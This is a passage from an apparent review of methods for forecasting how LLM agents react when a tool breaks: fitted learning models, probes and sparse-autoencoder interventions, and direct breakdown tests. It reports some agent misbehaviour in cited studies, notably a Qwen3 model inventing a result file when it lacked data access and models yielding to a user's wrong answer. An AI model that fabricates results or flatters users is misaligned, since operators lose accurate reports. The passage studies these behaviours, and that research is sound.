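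Part of the questionnaires' advantage may come from people describing themselves consistently, since Frey and colleagues also measured the real activities by self-report. Even so, an auditor should at least ask the agent how many failed calls it would tolerate. Asking takes almost no effort, and a fitted profile should forecast at least as well as the agent's answer.

### Held-out families and made-to-measure models

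A forecast for a new agent also has to work on models unlike those the auditor started with. Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *CogBattery* with 54 open-weight models from 23 families, such as Qwen, Llama and Gemma. The models did text versions of 13 psychological tasks, none of which was a bandit task. The tasks fell into five groups with labels such as working memory and cognitive control.

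If those labels describe real abilities of language models, a model's score on one working-memory task should help to predict its score on another. Hou and colleagues left out one model family at a time and predicted its score on each task from a single general factor extracted from the other 12 tasks. Adding the scores from tasks in the same group reduced the prediction error by 3% (interval −6% to 6%), and about 15% of all possible random groupings reduced it at least as much.

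The test could have missed a modest benefit. When Hou and colleagues simulated data with groups about as distinct as those in people, the interval for the improvement excluded zero in only 26 of 100 cases. The comparison with random groupings was more sensitive, since the true grouping beat at least 95% of them in 97 cases. The general factor correlated strongly with model size (0.80), so an auditor who forecasts that a newer agent will adapt faster should check that the profile predicts this better than the agent's size does.

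Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, had more success within a narrow setting. They used a model of polite speech in which a speaker who has tasted a friend's bad cake balances honesty, kindness and how they want to come across. They fitted the weights on these goals to language models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. On held-out data, the average squared error was 0.03, compared with 0.06 for randomly chosen parameter values. Random values are a weak baseline, and the held-out data covered the same kinds of conditions as the fitted data.

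Murthy and colleagues note that cognitive models are often made for one kind of task and don't transfer easily to open-ended language. Theirs requires a fixed list of things the speaker could say. When they had language models write the list, smaller ones couldn't produce options that covered the whole range from terrible to excellent. They also point out that the goals in their cognitive model come from studies of people and may not best describe a language model. To fit a learning model to a coding agent, somebody must similarly turn a long log of edits and error messages into a short list of options and a reward for each.

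### A test that could settle it

No published study seems to have fitted learning rates to a language-model agent in a bandit task and then tested whether they predict the same agent's behavior in deployment, though the literature is large and one may exist. For now, it is a reasonable guess, without direct evidence, that a high optimism bias makes an agent slow to abandon a broken tool.

The experiment wouldn't be especially difficult. The auditor fits a profile to each of a few dozen agents, breaks a tool in a copy of the real working environment, and counts the failed calls before each agent first switches. If the true correlation between forecast and result is 0.5, an 80% chance of detecting it takes about 29 agents. If it is 0.3, that takes about 85. These are minimums because models from one developer resemble each other.

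Before breaking anything, the auditor should publish the forecasts, the fitted values, the memory settings, the code that turns logs into options and rewards, and any rule for excluding agents. Fish and colleagues had to drop almost half of their models, and an auditor who chose the exclusions afterwards could make nearly any method look good. One sensible rule is to make no forecast for an agent whose fitted model can't reproduce its play in the original task, as happened with DeepSeek and GPT-4.1 in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*.

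If the auditor uses some agents to adjust the method, the final test should include only agents from other developers or models that came out after the forecasts. The agents also have to act live instead of replaying recorded histories.

The breakdowns should vary in ways that separate the candidate explanations. Making the tool fail after one, six or a hundred successes would distinguish the constant-rate learner from the counter. The tool could also fail on every call in some runs and on 80% of calls in others, and return either a bare timeout or a message that explains the problem.

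Simple baselines matter as much as the forecasts themselves, and each of these would tell the operator something if it did as well as the fitted profile:

| Baseline | What a tie would mean |
|---|---|
| The same forecast for every agent | The profile doesn't distinguish between agents |
| The average of the developer's earlier models | The developer's name is enough |
| The rate of switching after a loss in the bandit task | Fitting a learning model adds nothing to counting |
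| The agent's own answer about how many failures it would tolerate | One question can replace thousands of calls |
| A short trial with a different broken tool | The auditor could have tested the behaviour directly |

A sunk-cost test, which measures whether an agent persists with a failing project because of what it has already spent, could be another baseline.

The auditor scores a forecast by taking the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. The profile with rates of 0.87 and 0.10 and β at 20 gives a 33% chance that the first switch comes after the sixth failure. A baseline that spreads probability evenly over the first ten failures gives 10%. If the agent switches after the sixth failure, the profile scores ln(0.33/0.10) = 1.2 points more than the baseline. If the agent switches after the second, which had only a 0.6% chance under the profile, the profile scores about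 2.9 points less. One confident mistake therefore loses more points than two good forecasts gain, which suits an operator who will rely on the forecast to make plans.

The auditor should report the scores separately for each kind of breakdown. A profile might beat every baseline when a tool fails after six successes but lose to all of them when a tool fails after a hundred. The operator could then use the profile for newly installed tools, but would need another method for tools that have worked for months.

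## Inspecting model internals or testing behaviour directly

When a fitted profile can't give a reliable forecast, an auditor can instead look inside the network for signals that carry the agent's expectations. The auditor can also give the agent tasks like its real work, break something, and record how the agent responds.

### Reading a network's activity

As a language model reads text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Llama 3 70B, an open-weight model that Meta released in 2024, has 80 layers, each with 8,192 activations per token. If an agent expects its usual tool to work 90% of the time, its activations might contain that expectation in some form.

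A probe is a small model that the auditor trains to read a variable from the activations. The simplest kind is linear:

estimated V = w·h + b

Here h is the list of activations. The auditor picks the weights w and the constant b that give the smallest errors on some runs, then tests them on others. If the probe works on new runs, the activations contain the information in a simple form, but the network may not use it.

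Training a probe requires labels, but an agent's V can't be observed directly. A fitted learning model can supply estimates to use as labels. Once the auditor has fitted α+, α− and β to the agent's choices, they can use the model to compute a value for each tool and a prediction error for every trial, then look for activations that rise and fall with these numbers.

The search is harder than it sounds, because a network usually spreads one concept over many activations and uses each activation for many concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a second, much simpler network that describes the activations as a set of features, only a few of which are active at a time:

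z = max(0, W·h + c)

loss = (error in rebuilding h from z) + λ × (total activity of z)

The list z holds the features. The first term of the loss keeps the description accurate, and the second keeps it sparse. The autoencoder is trained without V or the prediction error, so the auditor checks afterwards whether any feature varies with either.

A correlation doesn't show that the model uses a feature. To test whether it does, the auditor changes the feature while the model runs, for example by setting it to zero, and checks whether the model's choices change. Researchers call this an intervention.

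### Prediction errors inside Llama

Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, applied these methods to Llama 3 70B. In their first game, Llama chose left or right twice per round. The first choice never paid anything but determined what the second could pay. The researchers therefore fitted Q-learning, an extension of the Rescorla-Wagner model that passes value back from later steps to earlier ones. Its prediction error is

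δ = r + γ × (best value available at the next step) − (value of the choice just made)

where γ sets how much future reward counts. With γ at zero, this is the ordinary prediction error.

Llama played 100 runs of 30 rounds, with random choices in the first seven rounds. Q-learning described its choices better than the same model with the discount factor γ set to zero. A model that only repeated earlier choices did worse than chance, which is odd because a repetition model with a free weight can always match chance by setting the weight to zero. We can therefore learn little about perseveration from this comparison. Demircan and colleagues suggest adding a preference for repetition to the Q-learning model.

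They then trained an autoencoder for each layer. The feature that best matched the fitted prediction errors was in layer 34, with a correlation of 0.58, so it shared about a third of their variation. When the researchers set this feature to zero, Llama played significantly worse, and its choices looked less like Q-learning. Setting the least related feature in the same layer to zero didn't make its choices less like Q-learning. This control may be weak, though, because setting any rarely active feature to zero would have little effect.

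In the second game, Llama predicted the moves of Q-learning agents crossing a small grid. Its predictions improved with experience and were better when the prompt showed the true rewards rather than random ones. Switching off four features that each had a correlation of at least 0.75 with the prediction error made the predictions significantly worse, while switching off four unrelated features had little effect.

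In the third task, which had no rewards, Llama predicted the next stop on a random walk through a network of points. Switching off one feature lowered its accuracy from 24.3% to 18.9%. Signals resembling the prediction error soon reappeared in later layers, so an auditor who disables one feature may leave other copies of the signal working.

These results make it more plausible that a language model does something like error-driven learning in such games, but they don't give its learning rate. Suppose an agent always uses a tool that works on 75% of calls. The prediction errors of two learners, with learning rates of 0.1 and 0.3, would correlate at 0.97. A feature that records only whether the last call worked would also correlate at 0.97 with the first learner's errors. The first game partly avoids this problem because its payoffs are fixed, so the prediction error shrinks towards zero as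 the agent learns a payoff, while the payoff stays the same.

### Noticing a change and looking for something new

An agent that works out that a tool has stopped working may abandon it at once instead of gradually lowering its expectations of it. Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, looked for internal signs of such an abrupt change. The language models they tested answered "left" or "right" to four made-up words, such as "baf" and "teq". From time to time, the correct answers to all four words flipped without warning. A learner that stores a separate value for each word has to relearn all four, but one that infers the change can answer the other three correctly after a single error.

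Eleven Llama and Qwen models, with up to 72 billion parameters, made this inference in only 16.2% of usable runs. Zeng and Wang trained probes to identify which of the two sets of answers was in force. In runs where the models made the inference, a probe trained on one pair of words was right 85% of the time on another pair, compared with 75% in other runs. The models therefore represented the hidden state more generally when they used it well.

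But just before each new word appeared, probes could identify the current set of answers with about 90% accuracy even in runs without inference. An auditor relying on those probes might have expected the models to adapt when they didn't.

Zeng and Wang also intervened by retraining the models. Training on sequences from the task raised the share of runs with inference to 76.1%. Training only to make the internal representation more regular, without teaching the models to predict the sequences, raised it to 43.2%. The second result supports a causal link between a more regular representation and inference, but retraining changes the weights, so it doesn't show how the original models made their choices.

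The study also differs from an audit in how it gave feedback. The history showed the correct answer for every past trial, whatever the model had answered, so it never included the consequences of the model's own mistakes.

An internal signal can also suggest why an agent explores badly. In *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively*, models had 500 trials to discover new elements by combining old ones. Llama 3.1 70B found 25 on average, people found 42, and OpenAI's o1 found 177. The researchers calculated two values for each element, uncertainty and empowerment. Uncertainty was higher for elements the player had rarely used. Empowerment measured how many discoveries an element could lead to, so "human", which leads to 83 new elements, scored far higher than "alien", which leads to one.

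Features in Llama's second layer correlated most strongly with uncertainty (0.73), while empowerment appeared most strongly in layer 72 (0.55). Features in the first layer best predicted which elements Llama would choose. The researchers concluded that Llama makes its choice before it has processed empowerment. A simpler explanation is possible. An element's uncertainty depends on how often the player has used it, so the first layers may just reflect how often its name appears in the prompt.

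Setting the empowerment feature to zero reduced the already small influence of empowerment on Llama's choices. Setting the uncertainty feature to zero made most of Llama's answers invalid. The uncertainty feature clearly affects the model's output, but an auditor can't tell what it contributes to exploration when the intervention stops the model from doing the task.

Even a clean intervention in a game would not answer the operator's question, because the calendar agent reads error messages and may reason its way to another tool without using the feature that mattered in the game. The auditor would have to find the feature again in calendar work and repeat the intervention there. Demircan and colleagues warn that their autoencoders suit only the tasks used to train them. A feature may also reflect the model's upcoming choice, which could be true of the hidden units that Hayes and colleagues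 studied in Gemma.

Access to model internals is the other obstacle. With closed models such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, Zeng and Wang could only count answers. For open models, the main expense is equipment. Llama 3 70B takes 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, and storing 18,000 sets of activations from all 80 layers, as in the first game, takes another 24 gigabytes.

### Counting failures in a bandit task

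The alternative is to skip the learning model and count what the agent does. In 2024, Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, in *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 this way. In the main task, one of five buttons paid on 60% of presses and the others on 40%, and most runs lasted 100 rounds. Total reward was too noisy to separate good players from bad ones, so they used three other statistics:

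- The suffix failure frequency is the share of runs in which the agent never presses the best button after a given round.
- The evenness score is the share of presses that went to the least-used button, multiplied by the number of buttons. It is 1 if the agent presses all of them equally often.
- The greedy fraction is the share of rounds in which the agent presses the button with the best average so far.

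The table compares two simple algorithms with GPT-4 under three prompts. Reward is the median over runs, on a scale where always pressing the best button earns 1 on average and never pressing it earns 0.

| Player | Reward | Never pressed the best button in the second half | Evenness | Greedy fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCB | 0.55 | 2% | 0.18 | 0.76 |
| Greedy algorithm | 0.40 | 48% | 0.05 | 1.00 |
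| GPT-4, basic prompt | 0.63 | 50% | 0.03 | 0.52 |
| GPT-4, giving a probability for each button | 0.33 | 0% | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| GPT-4, best prompt | 0.47 | 0% | 0.33 | 0.69 |

With the basic prompt, GPT-4 earned a higher median reward than UCB, even though half of its runs never returned to the best button. GPT-4 had only ten runs, and some had settled on that button early by luck. In games of 500 rounds, more than 60% of its runs pressed the best button only a few times, and its average reward fell well below UCB's. When asked for probabilities, GPT-4 had the opposite problem and kept spreading its presses over all the buttons.

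Only one of the tested combinations of model and prompt explored well. Its prompt included a hint to explore, replaced the raw history with an average for each button, and asked for step-by-step reasoning.

These statistics are better at detecting a failure than explaining it. An agent might never return to the best button because it ignores uncertainty, repeats its last choice, or barely learns from losses. Krishnamurthy and colleagues had difficulty explaining such failures from single decisions because the results depended heavily on which histories they used. Researchers could compare the explanations by fitting cognitive models to the same choices.

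An auditor can also count reactions to errors in ordinary tool logs. *SciAgentGym* defines two simple measures:

Adaptation = P(next action differs | failure)

Loop escape = 1 − P(next action is identical and fails again | failure)

If a tool is down, every identical retry fails, so loop escape and adaptation are equal. If the tool fails only now and then, loop escape exceeds adaptation by the share of failures after which a plain retry worked. That difference is useful to an operator whose tool sometimes times out, because an agent that switches after every timeout would score perfectly on adaptation while abandoning a tool that mostly works.

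### Breaking what the agent relies on

The most relevant direct tests of 2026 take a task that an agent can do and change something its usual method depends on. Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, made such changes automatically for agents that use the command line. They recorded successful solutions by GPT-5.5, identified an unstated assumption, such as that a folder was writable, and made it false. They kept a changed task only if the original solution failed on it and GPT-5.5 could still find another. The table shows how often seven models succeeded on one of the three benchmarks.

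| Model | Original task | Changed task | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0% | 74.5% | 22.5 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5% | 61.9% | 32.6 |
| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7% | 74.7% | 18.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4% | 74.2% | 15.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6% | 29.4% | 49.2 |
| Grok-4.20 | 71.9% | 35.5% | 36.4 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 64.5% | 23.6% | 40.9 |

Across the seven models that Singh and colleagues tested, success rates on the original and changed tasks correlate at about 0.92, and the correlation is even higher on the other two benchmarks. Ordinary skill is therefore a strong baseline for forecasting success after a change, and a fitted profile would have to beat it. Singh and colleagues conclude instead that skill on the original tasks doesn't reliably predict adaptation, and there are clear exceptions. For example, GPT-5.4-mini beats DeepSeek-V4-Flash on the original tasks but scores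 12 points lower on the changed ones.

The researchers also used a GPT-5.5 judge to find where adaptation failed. It read the logs and marked whether each agent had recognised the change, diagnosed it and revised its approach. GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 both recognised it in about 80% of runs, but GPT-5.5 went on to revise its approach in 77.5% and Grok-4.20 in only 47.1%. When the instructions described the change, agents recovered 72% of the lost performance on average. Most of the drop therefore came from having to discover and diagnose the change, and the rest came from agents failing to cope with a change they knew about.

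The change was in place before the agent started, so the old method had never worked in that run. The agent had to give up an assumption it brought with it, rather than an expectation built up from recent successes, so this isn't quite what α− measures. The scheduling test in which Ye broke tools partway through a session is closer to the operator's problem.

Sometimes an agent's right response to an obstacle is to stop. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) put 12 kinds of obstacle into software repair tasks and ran eight models on them. Some obstacles, such as a read-only file system, needed outside help. Others cleared after a retry or two, so an agent that gave up at the first error also did badly. For each obstacle that needed help, the researchers defined what an agent had to see before it could know that it was stuck. Agents saw this evidence in 98.6% of the runs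 with these obstacles, after seven or eight steps on average, yet a third of those runs continued to the 80-step limit.

Giving the agents a tool for asking a human cut the share of runs that exhausted their budget from 34.0% to 6.7%. Much of their apparent stubbornness therefore came from the lack of an obvious alternative to continuing. The effect was large for Kimi K2.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 but close to zero for Qwen3-Coder-30B, which rarely used the tool.

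The way an error reaches the agent also affects how it responds. *Same Error, Different Recovery* gave two Qwen3 models coding tasks that required data they had no permission to fetch. When an added software layer changed how errors reached them, the models reported the problem after a single request in all 12 runs. Without the layer, the larger model reported it in three of its six runs and invented a result file in the other three. These samples are tiny, but a gap that large should worry an auditor who tests an agent in a different harness from the operator's.

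Task difficulty can also make run length misleading. In *Failure as a Process* (2026), only 18% of coding agents' failed runs ended soon after an unrecoverable error, which might lead an auditor to treat long runs as a sign of stubbornness. However, *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) compared 19 coding agents and found that failed runs were longer mainly because harder tasks take longer. When agents attempted the same task, successful runs averaged 44.0 steps and failed runs 39.6. Counting steps without controlling for difficulty would have penalised useful persistence.

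### Failing projects, dead ends and wrong hunches

Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025), in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, adapted a classic psychological test of whether people persist with a failing plan for OpenAI's o4-mini. The model played a finance executive who invests $10 million in one of two divisions, learns how that division did, and then divides another $20 million between them. People tend to put more into a failing division if they chose it themselves. o4-mini gave most of the $20 million to the other division, and the failing one got $4.65 million if o4-mini had made the first choice and $5.18 million if a predecessor had.

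Barkett and colleagues report that 99.2% of pairs escalated their commitment to the failing division when two copies of the model decided together as equals, compared with 46.2% when one copy was in charge. These numbers need checking, because the paper also lists 0.992 and 0.462 as the average shares of money that one division received in the two conditions. Those shares would average 0.73 overall, but the paper gives an overall average of 0.487.

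In the last experiment, the model played an executive who had championed a failing division for over two decades, and it put 69% of the money into that division. The executive also had stock options tied to the division, an ordinary financial reason to support it, and the researchers didn't run a version without them. The researchers are probably still right that a simple audit of a single agent under standard conditions can miss how the same model behaves in a group or under pressure.

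*Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (Xiao and Yu, 2026) reports a better controlled test. Agents answered questions by searching small collections of invented documents. They started with a history of ten searches that had led nowhere, an equally long history of neutral searches, or no history. Qwen3-Next switched to a productive line of search in every run with no history, 87% of runs with the neutral history, and 23.5% of runs with the dead-end history. The content of the failed searches therefore reduced switching by about 63 percentage points beyond the effect of a longer prompt. Seven other models showed smaller effects, including 15 points for Claude Opus 5 and 5 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

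It's less certain that this was a sunk-cost effect, in which past spending itself makes an agent persist. Describing the same work as the agent's own or as someone else's made no detectable difference, and Bose found no effect of money already spent. The agent may simply have continued a pattern in its prompt, as a perseverating agent does in a bandit task. The lack of a detectable ownership effect contrasts with Claude v1.3's bias in the casinos, which disappeared when "someone else" had played, but the tasks and models are too different to say why.

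Xiao and Yu also had a user suggest a wrong answer and ask the agent to check it. Accuracy fell by 42 points for GPT-5.6 Sol and didn't detectably change for three Claude models. In their logs, models failed at different stages. GPT-5.6 Sol found opposing evidence less often. Qwen3-Next often found it but didn't open it. MiniMax M2.5 opened it in many runs and still gave the user's wrong answer in 45% of those. Telling MiniMax to look for opposing evidence made it open more of this evidence but lowered its accuracy by 10.5 points. A single "confirmation bias" score or a single learning rate would have hidden these differences.

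### Predicting success

Direct tests of working agents are expensive. One run through SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, costs $350 to $500. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, tried to predict the results without running the tests. Their model comes from exam scoring:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability of the model + ability of the harness − difficulty of the task)))

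For example, if the model contributes 1.0, the harness contributes 0.5 and the task's difficulty is 0.5, the predicted chance of success is 73%. A worse harness that contributes −0.5 lowers it to 50%. The researchers estimated the difficulty of new tasks from their descriptions, code, tests and reference solutions.

Accuracy here is the chance that the prediction ranks a random success above a random failure, so guessing scores 0.5. On new tasks in SWE-bench Verified, the method scored 0.84, compared with 0.72 for a baseline that used only each agent's average success rate. It scored 0.93 on new pairings of known models and harnesses. Its best score on SWE-bench Pro, none of which had been used to fit it, was 0.70.

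This evidence of forecasting is much stronger than any for fitted learning rates, but the forecasts are of agents' success, not their response to feedback. Ge and colleagues offer a useful control. An auditor could predict each agent's success after a breakdown from its ability alone, then check whether adding α− improves the prediction.

### The three methods compared

| | Fitting a learning model | Inspecting internals | Testing directly |
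|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | The agent's choices and their outcomes | Weights and activations, so an open model or the developer's help | The agent and a safe copy of its working environment |
| Cost | Thousands of short calls, then seconds of computing | Hardware to run the model, and researchers' time to train and check probes | Fewer but longer runs, and work to build realistic breakdowns |
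| What the result says | How quickly expectations appear to change in the task | Which signals are present, and whether changing them changes choices | What the agent did after this breakdown |
| How it fails | A wrong model still returns a plausible number | A signal can be present but unused, or can reflect something else | Error wording, task difficulty or missing tools can look like a disposition |
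| Forecast of adaptation | Untested in deployment | Untested in deployment | Good for very similar breakdowns, uncertain for others |

The main tradeoff is between how closely a test resembles deployment and how well it explains the agent's behaviour. In a realistic test with the operator's own tools and error messages, the agent may keep using a broken tool because of its expectations, its habits, its instructions or the wording of the error, and the auditor can't easily tell which. A bandit task removes most of these causes, so the auditor can estimate the rest separately, but it also removes much of what the calendar agent would respond to.

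Auditors can reduce this trade-off by adding controls to realistic tests. The neutral search history separated the effect of failed work from that of a long prompt, and describing the change in the instructions separated discovering a problem from solving it. But each control isolates only one factor and requires more long runs.

### One question, three answers

Suppose the calendar agent runs on an open-weight model, so the auditor can use all three methods. The agent's usual tool has worked 100 times in a row, and the agent expects its other tool to work half the time. The operator asks how many failed calls the agent will make to the usual tool, if that tool goes down, before it tries the other.

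The auditor starts with a bandit task and estimates α− at 0.1. As before, that means seven failures after a long winning streak, provided the agent gives old successes less weight. If the agent weighs its whole history equally, the number is 101. The streaks in the task are too short to show which is correct.

The auditor can train a probe to estimate the agent's value for a tool from its activations. The training uses short histories, where a learner with a constant learning rate and one that weights all outcomes equally have similar values. The auditor then applies the probe to a history of 100 successes followed by three failures, after which the first learner would value the tool at 0.73 and the second at 0.97. A probe estimate of 0.94 would suggest that the agent will persist far beyond seven failures, although a probe trained on short histories may be unreliable on long ones. The auditor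 can also shift the activations until the probe gives 0.4. If the agent then calls the other tool, the signal the probe reads probably affects its choice.

For the direct test, the auditor puts the 100 successful calls into the history, takes the tool down in a copy of the calendar system, and gives the agent up to 20 more calls in each of 30 runs. When the error is a bare timeout, the agent keeps calling the dead tool for all 20 calls in 26 of the 30 runs. When the error is a message that the service has closed, in all 30 runs the agent switches after one failure. Some models can't be tested with invented histories. Xiao and Yu couldn't test Claude Fable 5 this way because its safety filter blocked the histories, so an agent like that would have to make the 100 calls itself.

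The probe's forecast was right for timeouts but wrong for the clearer message, and the fit's estimate of seven failures was wrong for both. The agent switches tools after one failure if the message explains the problem, and usually after more than 20 if it doesn't. The agent never persisted in thirty runs with the explanatory message, but the true rate of persistence could still be up to about 10%, so the operator shouldn't rely on the message alone. The harness could replace repeated timeouts with a notice that the tool is down, and switch tools itself if the agent still doesn't.
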